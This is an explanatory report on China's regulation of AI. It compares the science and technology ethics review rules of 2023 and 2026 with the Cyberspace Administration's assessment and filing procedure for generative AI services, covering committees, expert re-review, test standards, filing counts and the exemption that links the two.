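# China's science and technology ethics review and the filing of generative AI services

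## The two sets of rules and what a CAC filing involves

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules for particular technologies and activities, written by different ministries and regulators, rather than through a single law. A company that builds and releases a generative AI system can come under two sets of these rules. One requires ethics review, in which a committee inside the company, university or institute examines a research project before it begins. The other requires a filing (备案, *bei'an*), in which the provider assesses the safety of its service and submits the assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator. The CAC issues a filing number if the service passes.

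Ethics review applies to research and development. For AI, the current rules are the 2026 trial measures for AI ethics review and services (the 2026 AI Ethics Measures). Article 2, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), covers scientific research, technological development and other activities in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Services offered to the public are the subject of a CAC filing. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures; Chinese text in 国家网信办, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) apply to services that provide generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

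When a company trains a chatbot and opens it to everyone, its ethics committee reviews the project, including what the model is for, where the data come from and what could go wrong, while the CAC reviews the chatbot itself. A university laboratory that trains the same model but only uses it internally deals only with its ethics committee. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model may do no research that needs an ethics review and still have to submit paperwork to the CAC.

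### How the rules developed

China's ethics rules start with the 2022 Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics, a policy document that, according to Geopolitechs, established the top-level design. It gave organisations little practical instruction. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), a client note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the ethics documents from 2019 onwards as broad guidance that lacked workable procedures. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) released a draft with procedures in April 2023. On 8 October 2023, MOST and nine other bodies published the final version, the Measures for Ethical Review of Science and Technology (Trial), or 2023 Ethics Measures, which have been in force since 1 December 2023.

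The 2023 Ethics Measures cover all sciences. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists work involving human subjects and laboratory animals first among the activities that require review. AI projects can be subject to review if they use personal data or if they fall under a general category for risks to life and health, the environment, public order and sustainable development.

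The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) posted draft rules specifically for AI on 7 August 2025. The final version is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, according to the full text in 中国科学院物理研究所's *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics. MIIT announced it only in early April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported, so the rules were in force for about two weeks before most organisations could read them. In May MIIT started a pilot programme in the provinces that host national pilot zones for the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

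The CAC started making rules earlier and moved faster. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), another Han Kun note, begins the series with the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. The provisions on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, voices, images and video, followed in January 2023. The term overlaps heavily with generative AI. The CAC published its draft of the Generative AI Measures in April 2023, the same month as MOST's ethics draft, and the final version was in force by 15 August.

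| Text | In force | CAC signed | MOST signed | MIIT signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | March 2022 | yes | no | yes |
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | yes | no | yes |
| Generative AI Measures | 15 August 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2023 Ethics Measures | 1 December 2023 | no | yes | yes |
| AI ethics draft of August 2025 | draft only | yes | yes | yes |
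| 2026 AI Ethics Measures | 20 March 2026 | yes | yes | yes |

The CAC, China's internet regulator, is not among the ten bodies behind the 2023 Ethics Measures. Those bodies are mostly from the science establishment: MOST, the ministries of education, industry (MIIT) and agriculture, the health commission, three national academies, the science association and the science committee of the Central Military Commission. MOST had, however, co-signed the CAC's Generative AI Measures in the summer of 2023, along with MIIT, the planning commission, the education and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator.

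By 2025 the CAC had joined the bodies issuing the ethics rules. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the August 2025 draft, lists eleven issuing bodies, with the CAC second. The official notice of the final text, in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), lists ten. The CAC, MIIT and MOST are still on the list, but the culture ministry and the financial regulator are gone and the education ministry is new. The CAC's place among the issuers matters because the final text allows some filings to replace a second ethics review by outside experts.

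However, a department that signs a set of rules does not necessarily administer it. Under Article 29 of the 2026 AI Ethics Measures, MOST guides ethics supervision nationwide, and MIIT, with other departments, takes charge of AI ethics. The CAC has only the duty, shared by every department, to supervise its own field. The roles are reversed for generative AI services. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview for practitioners, describes the CAC as the body that administers algorithm filings and security assessments, while MIIT promotes industry and helps write technical standards.

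### Which services have to file

A provider must file if its service is open to the public in mainland China and has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". That phrase runs through all three CAC texts, and none of them defines it. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, also from Han Kun, take the definition from an older regulation on security assessments, which the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued on 15 November 2018. Its Article 2 names two kinds of service:

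- forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-programs, or any service with such a function attached;
- any other internet service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions, or that can mobilise the public to take part in particular activities.

A chatbot that talks to one person at a time is not obviously either of these, but lawyers advise against relying on that. 解 and 赵 suggest it may be enough that a service is open to unspecified users, or that people can comment, leave messages or post. 王 and 杨, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a note from the law firm Guantao, go further and treat any service that provides information to the public as possibly covered. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers with direct experience of filings between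 April and June 2024 and reached much the same view, that all the usual chatbots and image generators count. The 2018 wording therefore excludes few services, and most cases depend on whether the service is public.

The boundary of what counts as a public service is less clear. A product sold to business customers is not automatically exempt. If the customer uses it to serve an open-ended public, such as in a customer service bot, 解 and 赵 think the authorities will probably treat it as public. A beta test with enough users may also count. An app that wraps another company's model may count too, because the CAC treats anyone who provides generative AI through a programming interface (an API) as a provider. A foreign service aimed at users in mainland China comes under the same rules.

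### From safety assessment to filing number

Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures requires these providers to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2022 algorithm provisions, updating or cancelling the filing when circumstances change. The separate generative AI filing, by far the most demanding part of the process today, is not in Article 17 and grew out of regulatory practice. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

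The security assessment (the Chinese word also means "safety") is primarily a self-assessment. The 2018 regulation requires one at launch, after a major change in technology or in the number of users, after harmful content has spread despite the existing safeguards, or on written notice from the authorities. In August 2023, 解 and 赵 still found three overlapping versions, one under the CAC, one that companies submitted through a police platform, and one under MIIT's telecoms rules. For generative AI, this overlap has mostly ended. Bit Wise reported that by 2024 the CAC alone enforced the generative AI rules. Companies now submit the assessment to the CAC as a report in the filing package.

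The algorithm filing is an online form. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), the company files itself as an entity, waits for approval, and only then files the algorithm and the product that uses it. It submits a letter of commitment, a description of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report on the algorithm, and the text that the CAC will publish. The provisions give the regulator thirty working days. 解 and 赵 put the actual time at two to three months in 2023, since companies usually had to supply more material.

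The deep synthesis provisions also require firms to file if they supply the technology behind another company's service. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once as a service provider for the consumer app and once as technical support for its business products. 王 and 杨 counted 1,919 published deep synthesis algorithms by August 2024. Lawyers told Bit Wise that deep synthesis filing is largely a formality.

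The generative AI filing is not. It goes through the provincial CAC office, and the Guangzhou guide describes it in six steps:

1. The company reports to the provincial office and collects the filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. It runs its own assessment, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It hands the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
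5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model and submits again. If it is, the file goes up to the national CAC.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical review. It then issues a filing number, or the company starts again.

The package contains the filing form, the safety assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also describes the product's functions, its algorithm, its training data and its content moderation. It supplies two kinds of test account, one with the extra moderation layer and one without, so a tester can see what the model produces without outside filtering.

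No article of the 2026 AI Ethics Measures requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, and the Guangzhou guide does not list an ethics committee's decision among the documents for either filing. Geopolitechs, however, writes that companies must submit such proof.

Offices seem to vary in how strictly they apply these requirements. The lawyers in Bit Wise's interviews disagreed on whether provincial offices test models themselves or mainly forward papers, and some said that the CAC had handed testing to outside agencies. They agreed that the tests prioritize content and that a company may go through several rounds of fine-tuning before the regulator is satisfied. The 2022 provisions give a provider ten working days after the start of a service to file its algorithm, but a public chatbot is now tested before launch.

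### The test standard

The assessment is based on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. According to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), China's standards authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025 and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The Chinese original, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has chapters of requirements for training data, the model and safety measures. Appendix A lists the main risks in training data and generated content. Appendix B is informative, so the assessment methods it contains are for reference and are not binding.

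The standard as a whole is also only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. According to Legal 500, recommended standards are not legally enforceable, though regulators and companies widely use them to judge compliance. A provider could in principle test its model some other way, but it would then have to persuade a provincial office that can decline to send the file upwards, and few companies would want to try.

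The best-known pass marks are those in the first draft, from October 2023. According to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, that draft would have had a provider check 4,000 training items by hand, of which at least 96% had to be acceptable. The model would then have had to answer 1,000 test questions with a pass rate of at least 90%. The standards committee followed the draft with a technical document in February 2024 and a draft national standard in May 2024, before the final text (CSET, 2025). A company preparing a filing now has to work from Appendix B of the 2025 standard rather than the 2023 figures.

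### Registration, and how many services have been through

A company that only calls a model someone else has already filed, through an API or another direct method, can use a simpler procedure called registration (登记, *dengji*). The local CAC office handles it and issues a launch number instead of a filing number. The Guangzhou guide exempts these applicants from the safety assessment report, the most laborious document in the package, presumably because the underlying model's developer has already written one.

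The latest official count is in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a CAC notice of 20 November 2026. By 31 October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. September and October added 133 filings, three of them for services that run on mobile phones, and 224 registrations. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the first ten months of 2026 added 497 filings and 520 registrations. New registrations, the lighter route, therefore outnumbered new filings in that period, whereas 2025 had 446 new filings and 330 new registrations.

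The CAC publishes only successful filings, so the pass rate can't be calculated from its totals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time.

Once a service is online, its provider must show the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently or on the product's details page. Providers that skip the procedure risk a warning, an order to correct the problem or a suspension of the service. In July 2024 the CAC's Chongqing office summoned the operators of several websites that offered generative AI without assessment or filing and told them to stop at once. App stores also check for filings. According to 王 and 杨, stores including those of Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi will not list a generative AI app until its algorithm filing is complete. In April 2026 the CAC opened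 a nationwide campaign whose targets included unfiled services.

### Work that never reaches the public

The third paragraph of Article 2 exempts companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, public cultural institutions and specialist bodies from the Generative AI Measures if they develop or use generative AI but do not offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers a laboratory's experimental model, a tool that only a company's own staff use, and a product that a Chinese firm sells only abroad. Bit Wise suggests that some firms may launch overseas first while they wait for a filing at home.

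Many models are probably involved. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that only around 45% had completed filing. Academic research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online.

Article 2 of the 2026 AI Ethics Measures does not exclude models built only for internal use. If a model may pose the ethical risks listed in the article, the developer needs an ethics committee's decision before work begins.

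## Taking an AI project through ethics review and expert re-review

The project leader starts the procedure. Article 9 of the 2023 Ethics Measures, in CSET's translation, requires an ethical risk assessment for research and development work, using a method that the organisation's ethics committee draws up. If the assessment puts the project within the scope of Article 2, the project leader applies to the committee for a review. The 2026 AI Ethics Measures keep this sequence and adapt several steps to AI. The 2023 rules still apply to anything the 2026 measures don't cover, so a company has to read the two texts together.

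### Deciding whether a project needs review

The 2026 text selects projects for review based on their risk. It names five areas of risk, and all but human dignity are also on the 2023 list. The 2023 rules cover AI projects that use personal data whatever their risk, so a low-risk project of this kind probably still needs a review.

Both texts also cover projects for which some other rule requires an ethics review. *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a guide to the 2023 rules by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, counts the CAC's provisions on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis among those other rules. Both sets of provisions require providers to have an ethics review system.

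A project needs review if it "may pose" ethical risks. This is a low bar, but the project's leader is the first to judge whether the project meets it. Neither text requires the committee to confirm a leader's decision not to apply for review.

### Committee or service centre

Article 4 of the 2023 Ethics Measures requires organisations working in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. The Measures do not define "sensitive". 顾 and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, regretted this in October 2023 because the word determines which companies must have a committee.

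The August 2025 draft of the AI rules required only organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", in CSET's translation, to set up a committee. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) points out that the final text dropped that phrase, and Geopolitechs takes this to mean that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have a committee. The wording is less clear, because Article 9 of the final text requires a committee "in accordance with" Article 4 of the 2023 Ethics Measures, which relies on the undefined word "sensitive". A small company that trains a model to sort invoices could argue that it needs no committee, though it would still need an outside review if the project fell under Article 2.

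AI companies have a practical reason not to rely on that argument because, according to Zhong Lun, an active ethics committee had already become a vital criterion for filing their algorithms.

A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include specialists in the relevant science, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, members of different genders and members from outside the organisation. For AI, the 2026 text requires expertise in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a summary from a European standardisation project in China, gives the minimum size as five, but five is the quorum for a meeting.

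The organisation must ensure the committee's independence while also providing its staff, offices and budget. The conflict-of-interest rules and the outside members help protect that independence, but neither text sets a minimum number of outside members, so a company could apparently comply with one or two.

An organisation without a suitable ethics committee has to use an outside one. In 2023 that meant commissioning another organisation's committee in writing. The 2026 text adds ethics review and service centres for AI, which provinces or ministries set up within existing organisations. These centres can review projects, carry out expert re-reviews, train staff and give advice. According to Concordia AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, has signalled that it may establish one.

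A centre may not carry out both the review and the expert re-review of the same project. The draft did not have this rule, even though it already let authorities delegate re-reviews to a centre, so a centre could have checked its own work. If a start-up in a province with only one centre uses that centre for its first review, the province has to organise the re-review itself or find another centre. Article 11 does not prohibit a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing the project.

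### What the committee receives and how it decides

The 2023 application is a general research file. It describes the project and its risks, the people and institutions involved, the funding, any conflicts of interest, and the consent forms and sources of samples, data or animals. The 2026 version is closer to a technical description of an AI product. The project leader must explain:

- how the algorithm works, where the data come from and how the team obtains them;
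- how the team will test the system, what software or hardware will result, and who is likely to use it and for what;
- what ethical risks its expected use could bring, and how the team will monitor, prevent and respond to them.

A signed commitment to ethics and research integrity completes the file.

The draft would have required applicants to assess the dangers of "misuse, and abuse" as well as intended use. The final text, which *清风物语* prints in Chinese, mentions only the expected application (预期应用). This matters for general-purpose models because much of the danger comes from uses the developer did not plan. A committee can still ask about these uses, since the 2023 rules let it request any other material it considers necessary, but applicants do not have to address them unless asked.

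Once the committee accepts the application, it normally has 30 calendar days to decide, with extensions for complicated cases. At least five members from different professional backgrounds must attend. Outside advisers may speak but not vote. Both the 2023 rules and the 2026 text require two thirds of the members present to agree, so four votes are enough at a meeting of five.

Under the 2023 rules, a committee can approve a project, approve it with modifications, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it. The 2026 text lists only three outcomes, leaving out approval with modifications. Geopolitechs translates the 2026 term for re-review after changes (修改后再审) as "approval after modification", but the Chinese means that the revised project is reviewed again, so an engineering team could have to wait a second time.

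An applicant who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the committee or centre that made it. The 2023 text set no deadlines for appeals. Under the 2026 text, the applicant has three working days to appeal and, if the grounds are good enough, the committee has seven working days to decide again.

### The six criteria

The 2023 criteria dealt with data and algorithms in one paragraph. The 2026 AI Ethics Measures replace that paragraph with six headings:

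1. **Human well-being.** The project should have scientific and social value, and its benefits should justify its risks.
2. **Fairness.** The committee looks at how the team chose its training data and designed the system, and at its measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation". Geopolitechs connects the last of these with ride-hailing and food delivery platforms.
3. **Controllability and trustworthiness.** The system should withstand unfamiliar conditions and interference, and users should be able to guide it and step in. The team needs plans for monitoring and emergencies.
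4. **Transparency and explainability.** The developer should disclose what the system is for, how it works and what its risks are, and use technical methods to make it easier to explain.
5. **Accountability.** Logs should make it possible to trace what happened at each stage, from the data to the finished system. The staff must also have suitable qualifications.
6. **Privacy.** The team must protect private data whenever it collects, stores, processes or uses them.

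The draft had five headings. The final text added privacy and moved human well-being to the top. In the draft, human well-being had shared the last heading with staff qualifications and risk control.

The text sets no pass mark for any of the six, such as an acceptable level of bias or a minimum test of robustness, so two competent committees could reach different decisions on the same model. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar point about science ethics in general in November 2026. She told the first conference of China's new national science ethics society that ethical positions have principles but lack concrete measures, which makes them hard to put into practice (刘垠, 2026, in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). Standards may provide some of the detail. Concordia AI reports that two standards and research bodies plan to write them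 for risk assessment, committees, service centres and reviewers' skills.

### Faster routes

Two members can handle a case under the simplified procedure if the project's risks are no greater than those of daily life, if the team is making a small change to an approved plan, or if the case is a follow-up review of a project that has not changed much. If the reviewers disagree, have doubts or reach a negative view, the case goes to a full meeting.

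The 2023 rules set a 72-hour limit for emergency reviews, including any expert re-review, but don't divide the time between the committee and the panel. For AI projects that need a re-review, the 2026 text gives the committee 36 hours. If the overall limit still applies, the panel has the other 36. The 2023 rules forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

### Checking the re-review list

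The committee also decides whether the project is on the re-review list. The 2023 list has seven items, and the annex to the 2026 AI Ethics Measures repeats the three that concern AI.

| Research or development work | 2023 list | 2026 AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesising new species with major effects on health, values or the environment | yes | no |
| Putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them in an animal womb | yes | no |
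| Basic research that alters the genetics of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos | yes | no |
| Clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological or mental illness | yes | no |
| Human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health | yes | yes |
| Algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness | yes | yes |
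| Highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health | yes | yes |

The last two items are separate, and a system needs to meet only one of them. A news app's recommendation algorithm could need re-review because of its influence on opinion, even if it makes no decisions about anyone's safety. Re-review could also apply to a system that adjusts a patient's medication on its own, even if the public never sees it.

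The wording of the public opinion item is also uncertain. 工业和信息化部科技司 (2026), MIIT's science and technology department, gives the Chinese in its explainer *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, where "and" (和) joins the capacity for mobilisation and the capacity to guide social consciousness. CSET translates it as "or". On the stricter reading of the Chinese, a system needs both capacities, so fewer projects would be affected. The text also doesn't define "human-machine fusion" or "high degree of autonomy". An AI companion that makes its users emotionally dependent affects their emotions, but it is unclear whether a conversation on a phone counts as fusion.

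SESEC compares these categories with the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act and finds that the Chinese list triggers an extra procedure but does not form a system of risk classes. MOST publishes the general list, while MIIT and MOST publish the AI list with other departments. Both lists can change. According to Zhong Lun, decisions on what to include should consider how mature and controllable the technology is, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the work is justified and necessary.

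### The expert panel

If a listed project passes the committee's first review, the organisation applies for expert re-review. Enterprises under the central government and universities, research institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry. All other organisations, including private AI companies, apply to the province. When several organisations work together, the lead organisation applies for all of them.

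The ministry or province convenes a panel of at least five people, made up of senior specialists in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that reviewed the project cannot take part. The panel receives the original application and the committee's opinion, and can ask the committee or the researchers to explain them.

The expert panel then considers whether the committee's opinion complies with Chinese law and ethics requirements, and whether it is reasonable, meaning that the committee assessed the risks and safeguards fully and appropriately. Under the 2023 rules, the panel takes account of the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science when judging reasonableness, so the technology's value to the country can count in a project's favour.

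The panel therefore checks the committee's work and need not repeat the whole assessment. A weak first review could leave the panel with little information, although it can request more explanation and examine other matters it considers necessary.

The panel can only approve or disapprove. Approval requires votes from two thirds of all the experts, present or not, so a panel of five needs four votes. The province or ministry normally replies within 30 days of receiving the application. The committee also has 30 days for its own review, so a listed project can spend two months in review without either body missing a deadline, and longer if the committee extends its time or asks for revisions.

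The committee then makes the formal decision based on the panel's opinion. It has little room to overrule the experts, because Article 47 of the 2023 Ethics Measures makes it a violation to carry out a listed project that has not passed both stages.

### After approval

The organisation must register a listed project on a national platform for science ethics within 30 days of approval. It submits the plan and the results of both reviews, and updates them when they change. It must also register its committee within 30 days of setting it up. By 31 March each year, it reports on the committee's work and the progress of its listed projects. Projects outside the list do not need individual registration, so the authorities learn about most of them through the annual report, if at all.

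The committee has to check ordinary projects again at intervals that generally do not exceed 12 months, and listed projects at least every six months. The committee checks whether the team is following its plan, whether the safeguards are working and whether the risks have changed, and it can suspend or stop the work. If there is a major change in a listed project's risks, the project has to go through both review and expert re-review again. Neither text specifies how large a change has to be to count as major, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks will have to judge for itself which updates qualify and then persuade its committee.

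### How Chongqing applies the rules

Provinces can write their own detailed rules. Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a guideline in December 2024, in force since 1 February 2025 (重庆市科学技术局, 2024, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*). It repeats much of the 2023 text and adds the forms a committee needs, including an application form, voting slips, a project ledger and an annual inspection form.

The guideline's scope is much wider than that of the national rules. It lists the management, development, supply and use of AI as activities that need ethics review, and its examples include policymaking, sales, procurement and consumption. Under a literal reading, a shop in Chongqing that bought a chatbot would need an ethics review. The bureau is very unlikely to have intended that. By its own terms, the guideline is general guidance, and other laws and rules take precedence over it.

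Each project record states whether the project is on the re-review list, whether the organisation reported it to the city or a ministry, and what the panel decided. The annual form covers the committee's budget, meetings, training sessions and number of reviews under each procedure, but has no line for rejected projects. The city therefore cannot tell from the annual figures whether a committee approved every application or turned down half of them.

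The forms also predate the 2026 AI Ethics Measures. The voting slip offers approval, approval after necessary changes, and rejection, with a space for other comments. It has no box for revision followed by another review, the outcome specified in the 2026 Measures for AI projects that need changes.

MIIT's pilot programme was meant to produce more experience of this kind. It ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026, and each participating province nominated one or two cities, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). Provincial authorities had to set up procedures for expert re-review and complete at least three re-reviews during the pilot, and the results were to help update the re-review list. In August MIIT told a press conference that it was organising review work in several cities (新京报, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). The minimum of three re-reviews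 in six months suggests that the ministry did not expect many applications.

### Penalties from other laws

Article 47 of the 2023 Ethics Measures lists the main violations: obtaining approval by fraud, starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, running a listed project without both reviews, and obstructing a review. Article 48 covers committee members who falsify documents, show favouritism or neglect their duties. Neither article sets a fine, so the authorities have to rely on another law for the penalty.

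Violations of science ethics are penalised mainly under Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law. According to 顾 and colleagues, the organisation or a government department first orders the offender to correct the problem. If the project had public money or made illegal gains, the authorities can stop it, recover the funds and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they can publicise the violation, impose administrative penalties and temporarily bar the offender from publicly funded research and from applying for related permits.

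Several of these sanctions matter most to a university that depends on grants. A private company that pays for its own research has no public funds to return, and a ban on publicly funded projects may have little effect on it. Unless it has made illegal gains or the case is serious, it may face only an order to correct the problem.

The 2025 draft named only the Science and Technology Progress Law. The final 2026 text adds the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The added laws give the authorities more options when an ethics violation also involves insecure systems or mishandled data. They may be less useful against a company that handled its data properly but skipped the review.

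The organisation has the first duty to investigate a violation. If the organisation or its head is suspected, the case goes to the department above it, or to the provincial science department if it has no department above it. Anyone can file a complaint with the organisation or the authorities, but outsiders will rarely know that an unpublished project exists, let alone that it never went to a committee.

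## When a CAC filing replaces expert re-review

Article 26 of the 2026 AI Ethics Measures allows an organisation to skip the expert panel for a project on the re-review list if the project is also subject to a CAC filing or a similar measure, and if that measure covers ethics. The case for skipping the panel depends on how far the two checks overlap.

| | Ethics review | CAC assessment and filing |
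|---|---|---|
| Subject | A research or development project that may pose ethical risks | A service open to the public, with its algorithm and model |
| Timing | Before the project starts, with follow-ups at least every 12 months (6 if listed) | Before launch for generative AI; within ten working days after launch for other algorithms |
| Reviewer | The ethics committee or a service centre, plus an expert panel for listed projects | The provider itself, then the CAC |
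| Criteria | Six headings, from human well-being to privacy | Safety of the training data and the model, and the provider's safety measures |
| Public information | The committee's rules and procedures, but not its decisions on projects | The service and its filing number; for algorithms, also their purpose and how they work |
| Failure | The project cannot start, or the team revises it and applies again | The provider revises and resubmits; launching anyway risks a warning or suspension |

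The criteria overlap most on fairness. Article 4 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to respect "social morality and ethics" and to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation or health, from algorithm design through to the running service. An ethics committee looks for much the same thing, but it must also decide whether a project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. The safety assessment doesn't include these criteria, so a pointless or harmful product could in principle pass it.

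### Two similar phrases

The phrase that triggers a CAC filing and the public opinion item on the re-review list share several words.

| | Chinese | Literal English |
|---|---|---|
| CAC filing | 具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力 | having public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity |
| Re-review list | 具有舆论社会动员能力和社会意识引导能力 | having public opinion and social mobilisation capacity and capacity to guide social consciousness |

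The CAC phrase and the list both contain 舆论 (public opinion) and 社会动员能力 (social mobilisation capacity). The CAC phrase separates them with "or" (或者), and public opinion needs only to be an "attribute" (属性) of the service. The list puts them together without a conjunction, so it could also mean a capacity to mobilise society through public opinion. The list also adds the capacity to guide social consciousness (社会意识引导能力), which the CAC phrase does not mention.

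The CAC phrase also differs from the list in describing a service (服务) rather than the research and development (研发) of models, applications and systems. A regulator can judge a service by what it does and who uses it, whereas an ethics committee has to predict what a system will be able to do before anyone has built it.

The two phrases probably both cover a large video app's recommendation algorithm or a general chatbot with millions of users. The CAC phrase also covers forums by definition, including a small model railway forum with an AI writing tool. Such a forum does little to guide social consciousness, so it would need a filing but probably not a re-review.

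A research model that can write thousands of persuasive political posts but has no public users could be on the re-review list without needing a CAC filing. No article applies the 2018 definition to the list, so a company cannot infer from the filing requirement whether its project is on the list.

The list's other two AI items, human-machine fusion and highly autonomous decisions, have no equivalent in the CAC phrase at all.

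### From administrative approval to filing

The exemption first appeared in Article 34 of the 2023 Ethics Measures. It waives expert re-review when the state applies "administrative approval and other regulatory measures" (行政审批等监管措施) to a listed activity and those measures cover ethics. The word 等 ("and others" or "such as") leaves the list of measures open, but Article 34 does not mention filing.

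In October 2023, 顾 and colleagues at Han Kun thought the exemption from expert re-review might cover clinical trials that need official approval, and the collection, storage and use of human genetic resources. Researchers would still have to meet the ethical requirements as part of the approval, but without a separate panel. The lawyers added that the exemption's scope would only become clear in practice.

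These examples fit the wording well. According to Zhong Lun, the rules on human genetic resources require a qualified committee to complete an ethics review before anyone collects, stores or uses the material. Applicants must meet an ethics condition, and the official check comes before the work it is meant to control.

Article 26 of the 2026 text extends the idea to the CAC's field. It lists deep synthesis, algorithm recommendation and generative AI services, and includes registration (登记) and filing (备案) alongside administrative approval. All of these were already in the August 2025 draft, as translated by CSET.

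Article 34 of the 2023 rules also required the approving departments, the regulators and the organisation doing the work to carry out their ethics responsibilities strictly. The 2026 text has no such requirement in Article 26, but the 2023 rules fill its gaps, so the duty probably still applies.

### Condition of approval, part of supervision, or both

The waiver applies only if compliance with ethics requirements serves as 审批条件、监管内容, literally "approval condition, regulatory content". The Chinese enumeration comma (、) between the two terms can mean "and" or "or". CSET translates it as "and" in the 2023 text and the 2025 draft, while Geopolitechs translates it as "or" in the final version. The Chinese is the same in both Measures.

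The choice between "and" and "or" matters because a filing is not formally an approval. If ethics had to be both a condition of approval and part of supervision, a filing could never qualify, and there would have been no reason to add filing and registration to Article 26. "Or" therefore seems the better reading of the 2026 text. The terms can also be read in pairs, so that ethics must be a condition of an approval but need only be part of what the regulator supervises for a filing or registration. Both readings are inferences from the wording.

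刘田龙 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, describes the legal nature of algorithm filing as disputed and proposes treating it as a factual administrative act, roughly one that does not itself grant or remove rights. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article on generative AI filings, argues that the authority's duty should be to receive the materials and review the procedure. On either view, a filing has no approval conditions in the strict sense, so the waiver must be based on "regulatory content".

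In practice the generative AI filing is closer to an approval, since the CAC tests the model and can withhold the filing number. A company could therefore argue that the filing effectively has approval conditions, but it would still have to show that they include ethics.

### How much ethics is in a CAC filing

Chatbot providers probably also have a duty to set up an ethics review system. The best evidence is in the CAC's older rules. Article 7 of the algorithm recommendation provisions requires providers to have management systems and technical measures for science ethics review, and Article 7 of the deep synthesis provisions also requires a management system for it. The Generative AI Measures have no equivalent article, but they refer providers to the algorithm provisions for filing, and 王 and 杨 classify generative AI as a type of algorithm covered by those provisions.

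Zhong Lun reports that a working ethics committee counts in algorithm filing, which supports this. The firm cites no rule, so its report is best read as a lawyer's account of practice in 2023.

The Guangzhou guide lists no filing document specifically about ethics review. The subject would most likely come up in the algorithm filing's statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security (落实算法安全主体责任基本情况), since Article 7 also deals with that responsibility. A company would presumably describe its ethics committee there, along with its other internal systems.

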